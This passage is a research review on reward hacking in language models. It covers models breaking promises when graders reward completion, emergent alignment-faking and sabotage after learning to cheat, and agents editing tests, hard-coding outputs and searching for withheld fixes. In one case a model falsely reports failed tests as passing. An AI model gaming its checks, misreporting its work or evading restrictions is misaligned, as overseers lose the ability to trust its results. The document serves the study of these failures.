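Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty in the same way, because a model's choice between loops and comprehensions is harmless. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

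| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a gap between two rates doesn't look small just because both are close to 0 or 100 percent. The early and late checkpoints also differed in this way on a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

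The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. This suggests that the checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what the grader appeared to reward, and that a developer who tested it where honesty seemed to earn reward would have seen a model that looked trustworthy.

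Training on exploits had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of whichever style the grader preferred, comprehensions or loops, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change its coding style, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general.

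The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking over time comes from a single run of one model. Training on the documents also produces a new model, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check whether it had changed in unrelated ways. They do cite supporting evidence from Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 internally represented more and less hackable environments differently, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

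In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the increase found in o3. This counts against any claim that reinforcement learning always has this effect. It is only weak evidence that the effect is absent, however, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warned that a null result with a new model might just mean that the model had not adopted the beliefs.

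Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did find more exploitation in the later of their two OLMo models. If both results are right, reinforcement learning can make a model exploit more without making it give more weight to its grader.

### How training selects a habit

Several researchers use an idea from population genetics to explain why training on thousands of separate tasks would produce a general aim. In reinforcement learning, a habit spreads if the answers that show it earn more reward than the alternatives, just as a trait spreads in a population if the organisms that carry it leave more offspring.

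The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) works this out for GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, the number of standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a share π of the answers have some habit and score, on average, g standard deviations above the rest. The group's average is then πg standard deviations above the average of the rest, so answers with the habit have an average advantage of g(1 − π) and the others have −gπ.

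Each kind of answer gains weight in proportion to its share times its average advantage. The habit gains κη × gπ(1 − π), where κη sets the size of the updates, and the alternatives lose the same amount. The log-odds L of the habit therefore change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π).

More training makes the habit more common if it earns more than the alternatives, so that g is positive, and removes it if it earns less. The factor π(1 − π) makes the change slow when the habit is rare. At the same advantage, the log-odds of the habit grow about 25 times faster when half of the answers show it than when 1 percent do.

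For Beam, the habit's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but adding its advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. The formula also predicted well how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. More reinforcement learning should therefore increase exploitation while an exploit earns more reward than the alternatives, and reduce it once the developer blocks or penalises the exploit, as the Qwen team did. The next section covers the harder problem of whether such a formula can also predict when hacking will take over a run.

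A habit can spread even if it doesn't cause the reward. The Price equation, also from population genetics, gives the change in a trait's average level as the trait's covariance with relative success. Suppose 20 percent of answers mention the grader. Because these answers happen to be better in other ways, an update multiplies their frequency by 1.2 and that of the other answers by 0.95. The share that mentions the grader rises to 24 percent, and the covariance equals this increase of 4 percentage points.

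*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in simulations where the reward depended on an answer's hidden quality and a trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely following the equation. A trait absent from every answer could not spread, because its covariance with reward was zero. An increase in talk about graders during training therefore does not prove that the talk itself earns reward.

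Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare them quantitatively. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework on real reinforcement learning pipelines.

### Would more varied training favour reward-seeking?

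*Physics of RL*, a blog post, hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on a wider variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer splits 10,000 training steps evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 steps of reinforcement if there are 10 environments, but only 10 steps if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader checks could be useful in every environment, so it could get all 10,000 steps in either case. In this example, adding environments reduces the reinforcement each narrow trick gets without changing how much the general habit can get.

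Doing the task properly is also a strategy that works across environments, so training on more varied environments should weaken narrow exploits without necessarily making models less honest. Reward-seeking gets more reward than honest work only where the grader rewards something the developer didn't intend. If most graders are sound, the two strategies get nearly the same reward, and training does little to favor either. It also does little to remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it, which is why Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding more kinds of tasks will solve the problem.

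*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training was diverse enough. When initial rarity and training diversity were plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking dominated and runs where it didn't was roughly a straight line. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start would therefore multiply the diversity it needs by a roughly fixed factor. The slope of the line comes from the toy model's assumptions, so developers can't use it to work out how many environments are too many.

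A direct test on real models would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of compute for each, and then measure reward-seeking in each copy. The o3 result can't isolate the effect of environment variety because its later checkpoints had received more training in total.

### When exploits spread to other misbehaviour

Learning to exploit tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere, as MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat on programming tests, mainly by training it on documents that described the methods. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable.

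At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. Half of its responses to simple questions about its goals contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When the researchers gave it a coding task from an AI safety project, it tried 12 percent of the time to sabotage the work in a way that would have made cheating harder to detect.

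These figures describe what can happen after a model learns to cheat. The researchers supplied the exploits and chose environments where those exploits would work, so the figures don't show how often production training teaches models to cheat.

After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Three other measures worked better: preventing the model from learning to cheat, making the later safety training more varied, and changing how the prompt described cheating during reinforcement learning, a method called inoculation prompting.

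In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and did so in more than 99 percent of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The model had probably learned from its training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. That association likely has less effect when the developer permits the exploit, because using it is no longer disobedient.

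This result shows that a model can exploit often without being misaligned more widely, so counting exploits is a poor measure of what else a model has learned. A fall in visible cheating among newer models, which a later section examines, could make them look less misaligned than they are if training has changed only their predictions of what a grader will detect.

Højmark and colleagues, citing Dubiński and colleagues (2026), point out that inoculation prompting can still produce unwanted behaviour in new situations. Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that the misalignment is gone.

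## Can the point at which hacking takes over a training run be predicted?

A developer who knew that hacking would take over a run after about 300 steps could stop at 250, repair the tests first or choose another training plan. Such a warning is most useful when repairs can't keep up with new hacks. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches may also teach the model to hide them.

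### How a rare exploit spreads

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes shows it. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) illustrates this with a model that had to find a three-colour passcode. With one passcode, 60 percent of its attempts succeeded before training, and all succeeded within eight updates. With another, no attempts succeeded, even in groups of 256. Because every attempt earned the same reward, training had nothing to reinforce and the success rate stayed at zero.

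An exploit that a model uses in 1 of 10,000 attempts will appear eventually, but when it first appears depends on luck. If each training step draws 256 attempts, the first hack appears after about 39 steps on average, but about 8 percent of runs would have no hacks in the first 100 steps.

Once an exploit has earned reward, the model uses it slightly more often, so it is rewarded more often in the next training step. A toy model of this growth multiplies the odds of hacking, p/(1 − p), by 1.05 at every step, where p is the share of attempts that hack. Hacking reaches half of attempts when the odds reach 1, which takes log(1/starting odds) / log 1.05 steps.

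| Training step | Hacking rate, starting at 1 in 10,000 | Hacking rate, starting at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 94 | 1% | 50% |
| 150 | 13% | 94% |
| 189 | 50% | 99% |

An exploit that starts 100 times rarer takes only twice as long to appear in half of attempts, about 189 steps instead of 94. It is hard to notice for most of that time. Halfway through those 189 steps, the rate is still about 1 percent, but it later climbs from 10 to 90 percent in 90 steps.

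In this model, a modest error in the growth rate shifts the predicted onset more than a large error in the starting rate. Halving the starting rate delays onset by 14 steps, while cutting the growth in the odds from 5 to 4 percent a step delays it by 46 steps.

### Does the growth rate stay constant?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) has data for testing the toy model. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each run rewarded a different word, so the word's starting frequency varied while the task and training settings stayed the same. The last column below gives the constant growth in the odds that would produce each result.

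| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half | Implied growth in odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 25% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 26% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 13% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 14% |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Just over 100 | 7% |

A constant growth rate fits the two most common words well but not the rarer ones. At 25 percent a step, "Tuesday" would have appeared in half of the stories after about 29 steps.

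The formula from the Beam report, described in the last section, predicts slower growth for rare habits, but it overestimates the difference here. With a fixed advantage, it implies that "Tuesday" should take nearly 40 times as long as "forgotten", but the actual ratio was about nine. The data are also limited. The starting frequencies look like counts out of 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

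*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives other theoretical reasons why the growth rate should change during a run. It analyses an idealised form of training in which an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and derives how the odds of a hack against a correct answer change. Hacks push the model towards more hacking in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so growth tends to speed up as hacks become more common. Learning from correct answers can make hacks more or less likely, and if it makes them sufficiently less likely, hacking shrinks.

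Both effects are multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that the checker accepts. Other things being equal, hacking therefore gains on correct answers about five times as fast when the checker accepts half of all answers as when it accepts 95 percent.

The difficulty of the honest task also affects how soon hacking takes over. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver" while openly rewarding the model for following instructions on things such as length and punctuation. When the model had to satisfy every instruction at once to earn the open reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. When the open reward was the average over seven instructions, which the model could gradually improve, this took 77 steps. Prime Intellect concludes that hacking spreads fastest when the model has little reward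 left to gain from the honest task, because the task is either too hard or already solved.

### Simulating a run before training it

Because the growth rate depends on so many factors, Deng and colleagues tried to learn it from small training runs and use it to predict larger ones. They recorded 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises.

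In 305 of the runs, the model was told that a function called run_tests would grade its solution, but it wasn't shown the function. It could write its own version, and the grader would accept any solution that passed that version. In the other 20 runs, the grader accepted any program that passed the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs. The researchers used a full set of tests to label each attempt as correct, a hack or something else. They defined onset as the point at which hacks reached half of the attempts.

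Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't model the network's parameters. Its state is a set of three probabilities for each training prompt, one for each label. The starting values come from sampling the model before reinforcement learning. SimHack then repeats two operations:

1. **Sampling:** it takes the prompts scheduled for the current step and draws outcomes at random from their probabilities.
2. **Updating:** it uses those outcomes to change the probabilities for all prompts.

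Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update rule is

Δ(t + 1) = Δ(t) + η × (A × Δ(t) + b).

Here Δ is the change since the start in the log-odds of hacking on a prompt, relative to the "something else" label. A second copy of the rule tracks the same change for correct answers. The learning rate sets η. A strengthens or weakens the existing change, while b adds a new one. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn and how well they scored against other attempts at the same prompt. Hacks on one prompt can therefore raise the chance of hacks on others. If no attempts are correct, the toy model is the special case in which A is zero and η × b is always log 1.05.

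The researchers fitted A and b to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same training plan. They then simulated eight plans for the 4-billion-parameter model, 100 times each, and compared the results with real runs. As a benchmark, they used five real runs of each plan to predict the onset in five others.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across plans | Loss for early onsets |
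|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 7.9% |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 | 8.3% |

SimHack could predict onset better than real runs of the same plan, probably because onset varies so much between identical runs that the median of five is a poor guide, whereas SimHack can average over 100 simulated runs. More real runs would make the benchmark stronger but would take a lot of compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and a single run of the larger model took about 49.

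The averages also include an easy case, the plan with a lower learning rate. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, presumably because hacking never reached half of attempts and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that plan, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

The last column, which matters most to a cautious developer, scores predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs will have reached onset. The penalty is larger when the predicted step is too late than when it is too early. SimHack was barely better than five real runs on this measure, and it was clearly worse for the plan with 32 attempts per prompt.

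### Why the starting rate is not enough

In Prime Intellect's runs, rarer words always took longer to spread, whereas Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate doesn't always bring an earlier onset. Both can be true because Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, which kept other influences on growth roughly equal. Growth rates differ between models and training plans, and in the toy model these differences easily outweigh a difference in starting rate.

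A low hacking rate during a run can also be misleading. When their 14-billion-parameter coding model was hacking in about 40 percent of attempts, Beigi and colleagues switched it to the complete tests, which brought the rate down to 3 percent. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and hacking was back at 25 percent within 22 steps. The original model had needed 164 steps to reach that level.

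The researchers could see this danger by questioning the model about hacked solutions, as described earlier. The share of solutions whose exploit the model understood barely changed while the complete tests were in use. In the original run, this share also rose about 40 steps before hacking did. Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5 percent of attempts, those with a high share hacked in 37 percent 20 steps later. Developers could use such questions as a warning during training, but only for exploits they already know how to ask about.

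The training plan has a large effect even when the starting model is the same. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, changing any of three settings moved the onset:

- **Prompt order:** starting with easy problems brought onset earlier than many other orders did. This may be because the hard problems then come together late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with hacks.
- **Attempts per prompt:** more attempts could bring onset earlier, since a rare exploit is more likely to appear. But a step with 64 attempts per prompt uses four times as many attempts as a step with 16, so an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean fewer attempts before onset.
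- **Learning rate:** the size of each update changes how quickly the model picks up a rewarded behaviour.

The researchers used SimHack to choose four promising prompt orders, then trained real models with them. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of honest, correct solutions before that point was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. The choice of algorithm can matter too. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a 2-billion-parameter model for one fixed refusal sentence, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest.

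### When hacking hardly spreads

Some attempts to produce hacking have largely failed. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and included hints that made each exploit possible to work out. It trained Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the flawed grader had missed.

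Deng and colleagues saw hacking take over in smaller models from the same family, so model size is unlikely to explain the difference. In their runs, one trick worked on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's graders each had a different weakness, so learning one exploit helped on other problems only if the model generalised from it.

After training on some exploits, Qwen models seem to rarely use new ones unless asked. EleutherAI fine-tuned two Qwen 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both exploited about 35 percent of the problems. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25 percent, but Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5 percent.

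An AI judge may be an easier target because the same persuasive tactic can work on every question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They mainly tested debate as a remedy, which a later section covers. Without debate, the model learned to add comments posing as the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its answers contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. Hacking developed even faster when the researchers weakened the judge.

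Kenton and colleagues also trained on a random fifth of the problems. The judge's reward on those problems rose faster than with the full dataset, but its reward on new problems soon rose more slowly, so a smaller dataset doesn't speed up every measure of hacking. Using fewer problems reduced the reward on new problems much more for a model rewarded for correct final answers. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, and warn that even a few hackable prompts could have an outsized effect.

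### What a prediction needs to know in advance

The starting rate of hacking is hard to measure before hacking is visible. In a follow-up, EleutherAI estimated the rate by inserting the start of a line of reasoning that leads to an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to begin that way on its own. At the first checkpoint, this method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, when the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. In the toy model, that error would move the predicted onset from step 167 to step 402.

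The method failed because most early exploits seemed accidental and involved no reasoning about exploits. The trend in the estimates correctly predicted which exploits would become common, but this was an easy test. The laboratory used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

SimHack's results also come from favourable conditions. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes in advance and could detect their use, and only 20 runs involved the second loophole. All the tasks were LeetCode problems, drawn from the same pool for the fitted and predicted runs. The larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one. If hacking appears suddenly above some model size, as it seemed to in some of the simulations described earlier, small runs might contain no hacks to estimate the growth rate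 from.

The onset of hacking is even harder to predict when nobody has thought of the exploit. Moya and colleagues proved that even a complete record of a training run looks the same whether all the answers the checker accepts are correct or some are hacks. Recognising the onset of an unknown exploit therefore requires other evidence of which answers are correct, such as an expert's audit of a sample.

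## Does exploitation grow with the length and difficulty of the task?

For software, tests that the agent never sees can supply some of that evidence. They matter more as tasks get longer, because coding agents now write more code than a developer can review, and passing the visible tests may be the only sign that the code works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a pass on the visible tests can be.

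The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification, skeleton code and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test may combine all three in a single query.

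One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, a reward hacking gap of 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each feature, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added.

### Longer programs

In about 2,000 runs, agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was larger for longer programs, especially in the worst runs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

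Code length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in this fit (R² = 0.21). The fit supports the claim that very large gaps are more common among the benchmark's long tasks, but it is too weak to predict the gap for a particular project. The 2,000 runs also cover only 30 tasks, and runs on the same task share its peculiarities, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of runs suggests.

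Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which increase much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 40 form 780. The number of visible tests barely changes, averaging 53 for tasks under 10,000 lines and 54 for those over 25,000, or one test per 96 lines and one per 840. The trend may therefore partly reflect sparser test coverage. The programming languages also differ, since most of the short tasks are in Python and all the long ones are in C or Go. An experiment would need to hold both test coverage and language fixed to isolate the effect of length.

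### Stronger models and longer search

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, had smaller gaps. They passed almost the same share of visible tests as weaker models, so the difference in gaps came from the hidden tests. No model's average gap reached zero.

Longer search did not reliably close the gap. In each run, the agent revised its program many times, and one of three search strategies determined which draft it developed next. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout and grew in several settings.

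Search can make exploitation worse, as one attempt to write a C compiler shows. The agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search strategy chose it because the strategy compared only visible scores, much as best-of-n sampling can pick a poor answer that the reward model scores highly.

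In an earlier study, the same team had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks where the program ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a full model rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. Some of these cases may be legitimate improvements rather than exploits, since speeding up a small part of a system may hardly affect the whole.

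### How much of the gap is cheating?

Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure and found that far more had features that didn't work together or mistakes in unusual cases. Weaker models produced more programs whose features didn't work together and fewer genuine solutions. The capability trend may therefore mainly show that stronger models are better programmers, and it is weak evidence about their inclination to cheat.

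Even a program that nobody optimised for the benchmark can have a gap between its visible and hidden test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of that gap arose because it accepted invalid programs, a fault its original test suite had never checked for. By contrast, some agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests.

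Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combined features. The database gap fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agents could write a better database once the tests required one. The C compiler gap rose by 25 points, perhaps because the agents struggled to satisfy so many tests at once. Both results could have occurred without any intention to cheat. The benchmark is good evidence that visible tests can badly overstate the quality of long programs, but much weaker evidence that agents cheat more on long programs.

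*SWE-Marathon* (2026) looked for deliberate attempts to exploit very long software tasks. Agents tried to exploit 15 of the 20 audited tasks, though no exploit earned a reward. The attempts used 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task. The study had no short tasks for comparison, but savings this large could plausibly make cheating more common as tasks get longer.

### Harder versions of the same task

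A better test of difficulty keeps the shortcut the same and makes only the honest work harder. Thaman (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, with tasks such as cleaning data, tracing faults in logs and speeding up programs. The agents had a command line, Python and access to files, and the shortcuts resembled weaknesses in real test environments. In one task, an agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found an index file that contained the answers and copied them, using only two calls.

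The exploit rates of 13 models ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero but was then trained mainly on example answers, had a rate of 0.6 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning increases exploitation, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

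The hard variants had 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard variants. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Standard variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
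| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but a rise in all 13 models is hard to explain that way. The hard variants also contained more decoys, which may have given agents more files to misuse, so the shortcuts may not have been exactly the same across variants.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven and found that exploitation rose sharply at a length of five. Some increase is automatic, because a longer chain offers more chances to cheat. If an agent cheated on 2 percent of steps at random, it would cheat at least once in 4 percent of two-step chains and 13 percent of seven-step chains. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that agents couldn't check for themselves. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1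 percent at length five comes from about five chains out of 65.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, controlled difficulty more finely. They gave five models three puzzles, including the word game Wordle, and planted a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code as shortcuts. They made each puzzle harder in five stages, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. For most models and puzzles, the hacking rate rose with each stage. Each combination had only 10 runs, so a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 16 points, but the same pattern appeared repeatedly.

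By contrast, models used the solution file less when the researchers made it harder to find by burying it deeper among other files. Two of the five models always read the file when the prompt gave its location and never read it otherwise. Exploitation therefore seems to depend on how much effort honest work takes compared with cheating.

Roth and colleagues found a separate effect of length when models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Models often took several games to find the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two of the five models never hacked in this setting.

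### Searching for the official fix

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested eight models three times on each of 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Gui blocked network access and removed later versions from the projects' histories so that the models couldn't access the official fix, then checked whether they tried to find it anyway. Some models tried to download it, searched the version-control system's raw storage for deleted versions or scanned the whole disk for another copy.

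Models typically started with honest work and began searching for the fix when that work stalled. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched. The two exceptions were simple tasks that involved correcting a malformed email address and adding a file-type label to an image format. By contrast, seven of the eight models searched when the task was to fix a fault in LLVM's debugging output.

Gui concludes that exploitation attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, but measured difficulty by how much a task's reward varied between tries. The reward doesn't vary on tasks a model always fails or always solves, so the result concerns tasks at the edge of what models can do, which may not be the hardest. Tasks that need more commands also offer more chances for one of them to count as an exploitation attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 made no clear exploitation attempt on any task, so difficulty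 didn't affect every model in this way.

### A possible mechanism

Repeated failure may link difficulty to cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks going well or badly. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story as a signal of how badly a task is going. In three models, the signal rose with the number of failed attempts stated in the prompt, but not with the stated running time.

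In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal also rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible programming task, then fell. The researchers next altered the signal directly. On one task, reducing it moderately cut the cheating rate from 97 to 39 percent. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept submitting honest attempts for longer. Reducing the signal much further stopped the cheating, but the model then often reported that failed tests had passed. On another task, increasing the signal raised the cheating rate from 41 to 87 percent.

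The evidence from the other two models is less clear. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose before the model cheated on one benchmark but not on another. Failure may therefore push some models towards cheating more than others.

### Difficulty and capability as predictors

A task's difficulty relative to a model's ability is a better predictor of when that model will hack than capability is of which models hack most. Thaman's and Roth's experiments show the link between relative difficulty and hacking in many models. Task size is only a rough substitute for difficulty. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, hacking became less common as datasets grew. The researchers suggest that genuine patterns are easier to find in more data.

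Capability only weakly predicted exploitation in the same experiments. Across Thaman's 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is about 0.26. In a broader comparison of 12 models by Roth and colleagues, the correlation between how often a model hacks and how often it wins without hacking is about 0.33, but it drops to 0.08 without the weakest model.

Relative difficulty doesn't explain the differences between models well either. Rogero suggests that task difficulty could account for some of the differences Thaman found. But Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded on 88.5 and 87.9 percent of tasks, so the tasks were about equally hard for them. Yet their exploit rates were 0 and 11.8 percent. Even on the hard variants, Opus 4.5 exploited far less than o3 did on the standard ones. Training seems a more likely explanation.

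A fair comparison of models' willingness to cheat would match tasks to each model's ability, so that all models have the same honest success rate. Otherwise, a stronger model might cheat less only because it finds the tasks easier. Impossible tasks are a crude way to do this, since every model's honest success rate on them is zero. When *Truthgate* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on impossible programming tasks, cheating neither rose nor fell steadily with model strength.

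## Do the more capable frontier models cheat more?

If a task is impossible to do honestly, any success must involve cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this to compare eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Its tasks are 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with tests that a model rewrote to contradict the written specification.

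Each task has two versions. In the one-off version, one expected value is wrong, so a function that should return 2 for some input has to return 3. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the same call has to return both 2 and 3. The researchers told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a mistake in them. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions, which could be established without judging its intentions. For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers discarded any version that the official fix or the unchanged project could pass.

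More capable models generally cheated more on the bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, passed 54 percent of the conflicting versions, compared with 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 percent for o3. With 349 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the order of the three could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 cheated far less, in only 13 transcripts from two agent set-ups, or about 2 percent of attempts. But it was the only OpenAI model in the comparison that doesn't reason at length before answering, so its training may explain its low rate better than its ability does.

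Anthropic's models went against the general trend. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were more capable than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less. OpenAI's newer models improved less.

Counting only passes can make a skilled model look more inclined to cheat, because failed attempts to cheat don't count. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, the reverse of the pattern in the last section. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can even cheat on it. This matters less for the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, which mostly just edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that take more skill, such as objects that compare as equal to anything and functions that change their answer on the second call.

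### How much the set-up changes the result

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on cheating in the conflicting programming problems. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time when told only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. The strictest prompt, which also included an instruction to stop if a test was wrong, reduced the rate to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3, so the gap between the two models depended on the prompt. The effect was smaller on the bug-fixing tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 percent.

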